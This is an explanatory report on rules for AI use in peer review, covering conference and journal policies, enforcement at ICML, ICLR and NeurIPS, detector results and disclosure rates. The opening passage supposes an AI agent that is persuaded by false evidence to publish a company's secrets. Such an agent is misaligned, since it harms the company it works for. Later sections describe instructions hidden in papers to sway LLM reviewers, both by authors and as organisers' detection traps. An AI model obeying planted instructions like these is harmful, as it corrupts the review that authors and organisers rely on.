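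More fundamentally, the agent has to judge its own case. Someone could use false evidence of a cover-up to persuade an agent to publish a company's secrets, and the agent might believe the evidence even after careful thought. Moderators would also have trouble recognising a real warning. In the discussion of the policy, one person claimed to have reached "mutual enlightenment" with AI systems, and another replied that a flattering chatbot had probably misled them. A message from an unknown account claiming to be a secret and unusually capable AI would look much like that claim. It would also be a new user's post written entirely by AI, so LessWrong's filter would probably reject it unless the agent had contacted a moderator first. No published post is known to have used the exception.

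## What do conferences, journals and archives require?

Most conferences and journals let authors use an LLM if they take responsibility for the result, but they are stricter with reviewers. The rules for reviewers range from a complete ban to permission with full disclosure, so a use that one conference accepts can get a reviewer's own papers rejected at another. *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025) explains the difference from the point of view of PLOS, a journal publisher. A reviewer who uses AI may leak someone else's unpublished manuscript, whereas an author who pastes a draft into a chatbot exposes only their own work. The reviewer may also assess the manuscript less rigorously or pass off the AI's output as their own, and AI makes it easier for paper mills to manipulate peer review.

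### One use of an LLM under four kinds of rule

Suppose a reviewer asks an LLM to list a paper's weaknesses, then rewrites the list in her own words.

Under a complete ban, a reviewer breaks the rule as soon as she consults an AI, however carefully she checks its answer. ICML's conservative policy is a complete ban that exempts only inadvertent use, such as AI built into a search engine or grammar checker. Kim and colleagues report that the computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV had similar bans in 2026, and Hoch reports that *Science* forbids its reviewers to use generative AI at all.

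Other venues permit only certain tasks. ICML's permissive policy lets her ask an LLM to explain an equation, find related work or polish her finished review. It doesn't let her ask for a paper's weaknesses, so she has broken this rule too. Rewriting the LLM's list of weaknesses doesn't change that, because the policy is meant to keep both the judgment and the writing human.

A third approach permits LLM use but requires disclosure. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, in force for the 2027 conference, requires the reviewer to submit her own original assessment and her exchanges with the LLM. If she went to the LLM first, she has no original assessment, and using AI to produce one counts as misrepresentation. If she wrote one and the LLM then added several new weaknesses, the mismatch between the two versions could also count as misrepresentation. In this case, ICLR's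 rule is hardly more lenient than ICML's permissive policy. QIP, a quantum information conference, gives her more freedom. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* lets her use the LLM's list of weaknesses if she has evaluated the paper herself, verified the points she relies on and disclosed what the AI did.

Finally, a venue could hold her responsible for the review, whatever tools she used. She could then use the list without telling anyone, and would be at fault only if the review was wrong or careless. Conferences often take roughly this approach with authors, but the large AI conferences all seem to restrict reviewers further.

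### Conference rules in late 2026

A single conference can have different rules for different tracks. In the main track of NeurIPS 2026, reviewers could use only an LLM that the organisers provided, and only on designated papers. This exception was for an experiment on AI-assisted reviewing, which required consent from both reviewers and authors. The track for datasets and evaluation methods had no such experiment, and NeurIPS banned its reviewers from using any LLM or agent.

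ICLR sets separate rules for authors in its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*. The table compares these with the rules at other AI conferences. The usual penalty is desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper without a verdict from reviewers on its merits.

| Who is covered | What the rule bans | What they must disclose | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 reviewers, conservative policy | All deliberate LLM use | No permitted use to disclose | Possible desk rejection of their own papers |
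| ICML 2026 reviewers, permissive policy | Asking an LLM to summarise or judge the paper, suggest questions, or outline or write the review | No stated duty | Possible desk rejection of their own papers |
| NeurIPS 2026 main-track reviewers | Any LLM except the organisers' own, on designated papers | No stated duty, but the experiment logs all exchanges | Possible desk rejection of their own papers for grossly negligent reviewing |
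| NeurIPS 2026 main-track authors | Naming an LLM as an author | LLM use that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | None specific to LLM use, though invented citations violate the code of conduct |
| NeurIPS 2026 position paper authors | AI writing beyond copy-editing and similar changes | How they used AI | Possible desk rejection |
| ICLR 2027 reviewers | Using AI to produce the "original" assessment | Any AI use, with their original assessment and LLM exchanges | Possible desk rejection of all their papers, or limits on future submissions |
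| ICLR 2027 authors | No particular task | Specified research uses, in a compulsory section of the paper | Possible desk rejection for falsehoods, plagiarism or misrepresentation |
| AAAI 2027 authors | No particular task | None stated in the call for papers | Desk rejection to multi-year bans for ethics violations |

ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences on language technology, may bar reviewers from submitting papers in the next reviewing cycle if they submit an LLM-generated review.

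### How ICML came to have two policies

In 2025, ICML banned its reviewers from using LLMs. When the organisers planned the 2026 conference, some senior researchers told them that complete bans were unrealistic. Others warned that reviewers who delegate their work to an LLM write worse reviews and lose authors' trust. The organisers agreed that people should judge the papers and write the reviews, but they were open to letting LLMs help reviewers understand papers and polish their reviews.

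*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) describes two surveys of the previous year's reviewers. The first went to 1,100 people, and 150 replied. Its stricter option still allowed limited LLM use, as long as reviewers didn't upload the paper, and several respondents asked why they couldn't choose to ban LLMs altogether. The organisers added that option in a second survey, sent to 500 other reviewers, of whom 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, about half would have required the ban for their own papers.

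The organisers were least sure about polishing. If they allowed it, some detection tools would become useless for enforcement, because a flag would no longer show that a reviewer had broken the rule. But about 70% of respondents said they were likely to polish reviews with an LLM, and about 40% would be hampered without an LLM's help with writing and might stop reviewing. The organisers therefore allowed polishing in the permissive policy. They did not allow LLM summaries, another fairly popular use, because they wanted reviewers to assess the paper for themselves.

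Because opinion was so divided, they adopted both policies. Authors could require the conservative one for their paper, but only if any of them who were also reviewers were willing to follow it in their own reviews.

Far fewer people chose the ban than the survey had suggested. Kim and colleagues report that authors required the conservative policy for 29.4% of main-track papers and that 16.2% of reviewers preferred it, while 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either. With 74 replies, the survey's margin of error was about 11 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. People who objected strongly to LLMs were probably more likely to answer the survey. Some authors may also have changed their minds once requiring the ban meant giving up LLMs in their own reviewing.

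The organisers conceded that they couldn't fully enforce the permissive policy, which let reviewers upload papers only to LLM services that don't train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it. They couldn't realistically check which service a reviewer had used. They did enforce the conservative policy, and Agarwal and colleagues report that the organisers desk-rejected 497 papers because of violations.

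### ICLR's response to AI-written papers and reviews

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any LLM use and held them responsible for the result. It also warned authors against hiding instructions in a paper that tell an LLM to review it favourably. ICLR treats this as attempted collusion, and if the instructions lead a reviewer's LLM to produce a positive review, the reviewer shares the blame.

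In November 2025, after authors' complaints and Pangram's scan of the reviews, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. Reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The organisers asked authors who had received such reviews to send the evidence to the chairs in confidence. They planned to use detectors only to pick out papers and reviews for area chairs to examine, and would not act against a paper unless an area chair or a more senior chair found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference.

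This was a sensible precaution against false flags, but ICLR mostly asked for evidence of errors. A reviewer who broke the disclosure rule by submitting an undisclosed AI-written review would probably have escaped punishment if the review contained no obvious falsehoods.

Under the 2027 rule, senior area chairs and the conference's program chairs may check the final version of a review against the reviewer's original assessment, which stays hidden from the paper's authors. ICLR also suggests that reviewers consider skipping the LLM and submitting the original, because it is more interested in their unedited thoughts.

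ICLR now requires papers to include a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors must report, among other things, whether AI proposed hypotheses, helped to write proofs, implemented methods or interpreted results. But ICLR only recommends that they disclose using an LLM to draft parts of the paper. Readers will therefore learn more from the section about what AI contributed to the research than about who wrote the text.

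### The NeurIPS position paper case

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of presenting new technical results. For 2026, its chairs required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors could still use AI in the research behind the paper. At submission, they had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The chairs thought that AI writing had little benefit in argumentative work, and that it left reviewers to check whether the text still expressed what its authors meant.

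The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram to check whether authors had complied, according to a NeurIPS blog post. Pangram divided each paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and flagged a passage if it put the probability of AI-generated text above 75%. It flagged every passage in 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%). This doesn't mean that AI wrote every word of those papers, because Pangram can flag a passage that is only partly AI-written.

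The chairs compared this with the previous year's position papers, the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, and papers from FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing. The 2022 FAccT papers predate ChatGPT.

| Papers | Number checked | At least half of passages flagged | All passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
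| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison with FAccT is a little unfair, because the FAccT papers had all been accepted, while the NeurIPS ones included weak submissions. But the two NeurIPS tracks are comparable, and AI writing had risen sharply in both. It was far more common among position papers, despite their stricter rule. An LLM can probably write most of an opinion piece from a short prompt, but a dataset paper has to describe work that somebody has done.

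The chairs then repeated the scan with passages of about 100 words, which would locate the AI text more precisely. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Shorter passages also made AI text harder to detect. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, which all scored 100% with the longer passages. Only seven scored at least 90% with the 100-word passages, and none did with passages of about 50 words.

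They also had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite ten passages from the 2022 FAccT papers in various ways. Pangram flagged the uses that clearly broke the rule and none of the edits that the rule allowed. But with only ten passages, the test could easily have missed a true error rate of 10% for a permitted kind of edit. The high thresholds protect authors more than this test does, because the chairs acted only when most of a paper's passages were flagged. Still, errors in different passages aren't independent, since one author's use of one LLM could cause the same mistake throughout a paper.

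The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers without a normal right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with another desk-rejected paper or with several solo-authored submissions. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or left out the declaration. A further 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% with none of these other grounds for suspicion, and the chairs gave their authors until 15 June to prove that they had complied.

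These figures seem inconsistent. If 12.7% of papers scored at least 90% with the shorter passages, the chairs should have rejected about 123 papers on that ground alone, not 77. The chairs don't explain the difference. The share of papers whose authors could appeal is also 12.7%, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

To appeal, authors had to supply an online version history showing the paper before AI edited it, right after the largest AI edits, and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its changes. The ban on AI writing was in place from the start, but the audit trail requirement came after the scan. An author who had followed the rule but used a program without version history could have had trouble proving it, although the chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence. The chairs expect such audit trails to become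 standard.

Authors with the highest scores couldn't appeal, which is odd because some may have had a version history that cleared them. Authors did benefit from honesty, though. A paper that scored 60% could stay under consideration if its authors had declared their AI use, but not if they had denied it. By the chairs' figures, roughly 300 papers with at least half of their passages flagged were not rejected, and their authors did not have to provide evidence.

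The same text might have been acceptable in the main track, where NeurIPS let authors use any tool to write a paper, provided the content was correct and original.

### Journals and preprint archives

Journals, like conferences, differ over what a reviewer may show an LLM. *Nature* lets reviewers use AI only for help with language and tells them to keep manuscripts out of "unsecured or public AI tools", according to Kim and colleagues. Conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery also allow help with language but forbid reviewers from sharing any of a paper's content with an LLM. PLOS and the publisher Wiley let reviewers use AI for tasks such as translating or editing their own comments, Hoch reports.

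Authors face more uniform rules. In 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, said that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, and that authors must disclose how they used such tools. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) adopted similar recommendations that year. The preprint server arXiv asked authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and held them responsible for everything in their papers. SSRN, Elsevier's preprint archive, updated its rules in August 2026. *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?* permits authors to use AI for help with language, translation and finding literature if they critically review the results.

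Some publishers that restrict reviewers' use of AI are considering using it themselves. Hoch admits that this may look hypocritical, but argues that a journal can run AI on a secure system that keeps manuscripts out of training data. That addresses the concern about confidentiality but not the one about judgment. AAAI addresses both at its 2027 conference by adding a clearly labelled AI review that contains no rating or recommendation. Reviewers see it only after submitting their own reviews, so it can't influence their first opinion.

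### National guidelines, web standards and EU law

A few rules apply beyond individual conferences and journals. South Korea, for example, has guidelines that ban hidden prompts and restrict AI use, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

In April 2026, the W3C was still drafting its position on the use of LLMs in standards work. Its Credentials Community Group, whose members had begun to suspect one another of being bots, already barred bots from its mailing list. The group's chairs wanted a temporary rule until the W3C finished. Alkhraishi (2026), one of the chairs, asked members to consider three options, all of which would ban LLMs and agents from the list. They differed on the group's specifications. One option banned AI there too, another allowed LLMs and agents if members disclosed their use, and the third allowed LLMs but not autonomous agents. Alkhraishi acknowledged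 that many members struggle with English and that LLMs help them, but thought that nobody should have to read what the sender hadn't bothered to write.

The European Union's AI Act probably covers little of the text in peer review. Article 50 requires those who use AI professionally to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A confidential review isn't published, and a journal article will usually qualify for the exception. Article 50 also requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That duty is more relevant to an agent posing as a person on a mailing list, but it falls on the system's provider, whom the other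 members may be unable to identify.

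## Do disclosure rules work, and what are the alternatives?

Rules on AI use change behaviour, but much less than the people who write them intend. A ban on LLMs at ICML 2026 reduced the amount of AI text in reviews, yet of the reviewers under the ban who answered a survey, more than a fifth admitted using an LLM. Most leading journals tell authors to disclose AI use, but almost no papers contain a disclosure. Authors have a reason not to disclose, because admitting to AI use can make people trust them less. The alternatives mostly address other problems. An official AI review can catch errors and a named sponsor can answer for an agent, but neither shows who wrote a particular message.

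### What ICML reviewers admitted

In July 2026, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of ICML's reviewers and area chairs and received 1,486 responses. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the conservative policy, which banned LLMs, 165 reported using one. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 reported at least one use the policy explicitly forbade. The team also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram.

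| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who reported any LLM use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who reported a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written, by the paper's policy | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| The same, for reviewers assigned to a policy at random | 48.2% | 35.4% |

Under the permissive policy, 24.2% of reviewers had an LLM brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. More reviewers (40.7%) used an LLM to check whether the paper was technically correct, a use the policy didn't mention. A reviewer who asks an LLM whether a proof works could call that either understanding the paper or delegating judgment of it.

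Reviewers who thought some of their LLM use had been inappropriate, or nearly so, mostly blamed their reviewing load, lack of time and uncertainty about the rules. One admitted that the LLM might have changed their final judgment. Uncertainty is a reasonable excuse under the permissive policy but hardly under a total ban, unless the reviewer had forgotten which policy applied. Two months after the reviewing period, 124 respondents couldn't say which policy they had been under.

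The true rates of rule-breaking are probably higher than the survey found. It excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught, and only about 7% of all reviewers took part. Of those who did, 41% had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Kim's team adjusted for this difference and the rates barely changed (23.3% and 35.9%). But no adjustment can account for reviewers who broke the rules and ignored the survey, or who denied breaking them because they had seen the conference reject hundreds of papers for the same offence.

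Pangram's results also suggest that the survey missed many violations. Pangram rarely flags text that a person wrote unaided, so if only 22.5% of reviewers under the ban had used an LLM, it should have classed more than three quarters of their reviews as human-written. It classed about half that way. Some of the difference may come from grammar checkers, which the ban allowed and some of which now rewrite whole sentences. Even so, the real rate could well be closer to twice what reviewers admitted.

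The ban still had an effect. Among reviewers the organisers assigned at random, the share of human-written reviews was about 13 percentage points higher under the ban. Of the reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 61.7% cited the policy. Many of them also had other reasons, but plenty of people evidently follow a rule they could break with little risk.

### Punishing the reviewers who were caught

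The hidden-phrase test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were subject to the ban. The organisers deleted those reviews, according to Agarwal and colleagues. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because the test had flagged more than half of each one's reviews. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the organisers desk-rejected the 497 papers on whose behalf they were reviewing. The other 108 had no paper at stake in this way.

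The penalty was severe for the reviewers who were caught. It also affected co-authors who may have known nothing about the review, and area chairs had to look for replacement reviewers. But few violators were caught. About 11,000 reviewers were under the conservative policy. If 22.5% of the reviewers the test did not flag had also used an LLM, it caught fewer than one violator in five, or nearer one in ten if Pangram's results are a better guide. An average submission had about a 27% chance of acceptance, so a reviewer with one such paper who secretly used an LLM had at most about a 5% chance of losing an acceptance they would otherwise have had.

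The test flagged a higher share of reviews under the permissive policy, but ICML took no action over them. A match was weaker evidence of a violation there, because a reviewer could follow the rules and still end up with the hidden phrase by uploading the paper to understand it and then asking the same LLM to polish a finished review.

NeurIPS 2026 also put hidden instructions in papers, and some of its reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover, who wrote that a trap that "presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer saw the hidden text in one paper when he converted the PDF to a Word document, and he at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate an AI reviewer. He withdrew the rejection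 only after finding instructions in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit. He worries that other reviewers made the same mistake and never corrected it.

Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the reviewers' copy of her own. She thinks the method may remove some bad reviews but blames reviewers too much for the wider problems of peer review. If NeurIPS did use the same phrases throughout, it also lost the protection against false flags that ICML got by choosing phrases at random. The NeurIPS phrases that The Transmitter quotes include "The claims of the paper", which any reviewer might write.

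The NeurIPS organisers replied that they couldn't discuss the instructions in detail without making them less effective, and that they were telling any reviewer who noticed them not to penalise the paper. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without making any effort. Shah's answer addresses fairness to authors, who deserve a reviewer's attention, but not Auer's practical complaint. Conferences could largely fix that problem by warning every reviewer that the organisers may have hidden text in the papers, though a warning would also help people evade the test. Several respondents to the ICML survey already considered the test obsolete because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

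### Journals ask and few authors answer

Most leading journals require disclosure instead of banning AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and 1,529 had no policy they could identify. They then estimated the share of AI text in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. That share rose at about the same rate in journals with a policy as in those without one.

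That comparison is a poor test of disclosure rules, because nearly all of these journals allow AI writing and ask only that authors disclose it. A better test is whether authors comply. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text the team could search, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% by early 2025.

He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. This ratio is rough because it divides the estimated share of text written by AI, about 17%, by the share of papers with a disclosure. The team also searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, while a few journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. Some policies may have been too new to affect papers already in progress. These limitations don't come close to explaining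 the whole gap.

Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of the journals had one, so we would expect roughly the same share if the policies made no difference. The figure therefore doesn't support He and Bu's suggestion that policies may still be encouraging some researchers to disclose.

Asking authors directly seems to help a little. Since 2023, the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, has required authors and reviewers to answer questions about AI use (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*). The share of its authors who declared AI use rose from 1.6% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2025, according to HighWire Press. Half of these declarations were for language editing, and only 8% were for drafting text. The true rate of AI use was probably several times higher, if cancer research is typical. According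 to *Nature* figures cited by Briefly, 23% of the abstracts submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research in 2024 probably contained LLM text, and fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use.

Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, but the 109 computer scientists surveyed for the paper thought help with readability rarely needed to be disclosed. They rated disclosure most necessary for creating artificial datasets, developing theories and proposing hypotheses. They also expected authors to state that they took responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP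 ones didn't.

Disclosure rules fall short partly because they are vague. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had a disclosure policy, and 21 of those used the Association for Computing Machinery's. None of the field's main societies specified what a disclosure statement should contain. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a standard template and sorting research tasks by whether authors must, should or needn't disclose using AI for them.

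ICLR has since moved in this direction by requiring a disclosure section that covers specific research tasks. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* examined the statements in 160 papers submitted for 2027. In 98 of them, authors reported more than help with writing, and in 24 they reported that AI had done research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. Nobody claimed to have used no AI. AI use had also grown in the meantime, so the new form doesn't explain all of this disclosure, but many authors will evidently disclose substantial use if a conference asks about it plainly.

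### The price of admitting it

Authors who don't disclose AI use may be making a sensible choice. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments and found each time that people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading, and that clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed AI use 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it, and when disclosure was compulsory.

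Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. Whether concealment pays therefore depends on the odds of exposure. Suppose disclosing costs an author *d* in lost trust, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. A purely self-interested author will keep quiet if

*p* × *e* < *d*

If the penalty for being exposed is twice the penalty for disclosing, self-interest favors staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. In ICML's test, that chance seems to have been about one in five at best. At that rate, the penalty for exposure would have to be at least five times the penalty for disclosure before self-interest favored honesty. Many authors are honest anyway, but a disclosure rule that depends on self-interest needs either much better detection or a much smaller penalty for honesty.

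The penalty may be smaller in science. The people judged in these experiments included supervisors, analysts and designers, but apparently not researchers submitting papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which machine learning experts read abstracts written by people, by an LLM, or by people with an LLM's edits. Readers who were told how each abstract was written rated all three kinds higher than readers who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often. Reviewers who disclose AI use may not be penalized much either. Editors at the JAMA Network rated their reports about the same as those from other reviewers, according to HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*.

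The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) reports that editors at the AACR journals were less likely to send papers out for review if they were flagged as AI-generated, and calls this "institutional bias against stated AI usage". But the flags came from a detector, not from authors' own statements, so the finding doesn't establish a penalty for disclosure in real peer review. Editors may have turned down weak papers that also contained AI text.

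### How AI reviewers react to a disclosure

AI systems increasingly read these statements too, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tests how they respond. The team took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and changed only the text of the section on AI use. They wrote one statement for each level of AI involvement and had six AI reviewers rate the versions, producing 23,652 reviews. Five of the reviewers were Claude and Gemini models. The sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. The table shows how each statement changed the average rating on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

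| What the statement disclosed | Real papers at this level, of 160 | Change in average rating, lowest to highest | Reviewers with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with writing | 61 | −0.07 to +0.13 | 0 of 6 |
| Help with code | 37 | −0.03 to +0.09 | 0 of 4 |
| Help with research | 37 | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| An AI agent ran the experiments and drafted the paper | 24 | −0.48 to +0.03 | 3 of 6 |
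| AI did everything | 0 | −4.12 to −0.22 | 6 of 6 |

The team found no evidence of a penalty for ordinary help, and the margins of error make it unlikely that any reviewer took off more than about 0.2 points for it. The three reviewers that significantly marked down the work of AI agents were Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

To test whether such a penalty could change decisions, the team simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers as ranked by one AI reviewer. They then added a disclosure that an agent had done the research to one accepted paper at a time. For reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that were now rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when the team simply reran the reviewer. The effect would probably be smaller at a real conference, because none leaves the decision to a single AI.

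The study also used only one wording for each level. Among the disclosures of AI use, only the statement that AI did everything didn't say that the authors took responsibility, which may have lowered its scores. The language models ran with little reasoning, and the results don't show how human reviewers would react.

The team considers it unfair to mark down identical work because of who or what did it, and thinks a doubtful reviewer should check the evidence instead. This is right for anything the reviewer can check. But reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so they have to trust that someone ran them properly, and it is reasonable to want to know who. The team also advises conferences to require disclosure but hide it from reviewers. This is sound either way, because it gives the public a record and removes much of the author's reason to lie. In its own unusually full disclosure, the team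 states that Claude helped design the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text.

### Do bans teach people to hide AI use?

AACR banned its reviewers from using AI in late 2023. Signs of AI in their reports fell by half, then began to rise again. HighWire Press concluded that the ban hadn't stopped reviewers from experimenting with AI and had "simply made it less visible".

The figures don't support the second part. They come from a detector that can count only visible AI text, so the count would have stayed low if reviewers had learned to hide their AI use. The rise suggests that the ban lost its effect, or that it held back some reviewers while others started using LLMs. Nobody can tell which without a similar group of journals that had no ban.

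The ICML trial included such a comparison, and it showed less AI text under the ban. Concealment could explain some of the difference, if reviewers under the ban reworded the LLM's output. But many reviewers said they avoided LLMs because of the policy, so concealment is unlikely to explain most of it.

Under a ban, reviewers cannot disclose LLM use without admitting to an offence, so organisers learn less about how reviewers work. But authors at thousands of journals also conceal AI use that is permitted, so bans are not the only reason people hide it. The more serious objection is that bans are unfair. One respondent to the ICML survey said that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Honest reviewers give up a time-saving tool that careful cheats keep using. Other respondents argued that any permitted use soon expands, and preferred a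 total ban even if some people broke it.

Kim and colleagues favour clearer guidance and a form on which reviewers can report LLM use without embarrassment. These would help reviewers who are unsure of the rules, but someone who has pasted in a whole LLM-written review presumably won't report it.

### Labelled AI reviews at AAAI-26

A conference can also provide AI reviews itself. At AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work, and it then criticised and revised its own draft. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. They took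 less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered as a sponsor.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the people overseeing them. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and dwelt too much on minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. Just under half of the committee members who responded thought the AI had missed something that a human reviewer would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

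An official AI system can also produce better reviews than a reviewer secretly using an LLM would. Biswas and colleagues had an LLM plant 783 flaws in published papers. Their system found 64% of them, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 43%. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, but the comparison between the two methods is fair.

When a conference supplies a labelled AI review, area chairs know that one of the opinions is a machine's, and reviewers gain less by secretly generating another. In the AAAI pilot, only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so it didn't simply replace their own judgment. But it replaced no human reviewer, so it saved nobody any work. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the AAAI study also doesn't cover how human reviewers were using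 AI in private. The pilot may have made hidden use easier, because a reviewer could reword the official review and submit it as a second opinion.

AAAI was probably wise to leave out scores. When Verma and colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a language technology conference, four accepted nearly every paper and the other two accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. About 54% of respondents to an ICML survey supported a pilot of AI reviews, though most of those wanted authors to be able to opt in, and 30% opposed any use of fully automated reviews.

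### AI feedback for human reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 that used AI to critique reviews instead of papers. The trial covered 44,831 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system of five LLMs checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. If it found any, it sent the reviewer suggestions, which they could ignore. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

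Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, who received none. The feedback therefore probably prompted about 17 in every 100 reviewers to revise. In a blind comparison of 100 revised reviews with their originals, two researchers preferred the revised version 89 times. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews that adopted most of the suggestions, so this figure describes the best cases. The feedback had no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted.

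This approach targets careless reviewing, which matters to authors whether or not AI is involved, and it leaves the scores and judgment to a person. It does not identify reviews written by an LLM, and it can add AI text to human reviews. In one example from the trial, a reviewer complained that a method was tested on too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The authors saw only the final version, so they would have assumed the reviewer wrote the questions.

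### Publishing reviews and limiting submissions

In another survey, which Kim and colleagues cite, machine learning researchers said that publishing reviews can deter people from submitting AI-generated ones. ICLR publishes every review, yet Pangram labelled a fifth of its 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, which suggests that the deterrent is weak. Reviewers remain anonymous, so a poor review doesn't damage the reviewer's reputation.

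Publishing reviews lets outsiders check them, which is how the scale of AI reviewing at ICLR became known. It is also a growing threat to privacy, because LLMs can now identify many anonymous reviewers from their writing. Being identified is riskier for a junior researcher who criticises a famous laboratory's paper than for an established one. This risk also gives reviewers a legitimate reason to let an LLM rewrite their text, since that would disguise their style.

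Limits on submissions address heavy workloads, the reason reviewers gave for breaking the rules. ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, and its main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each. Survey respondents most often said that conferences could support good reviewing by assigning fewer papers to each reviewer. Ma's argument about the burden of checking also supports limiting submissions.

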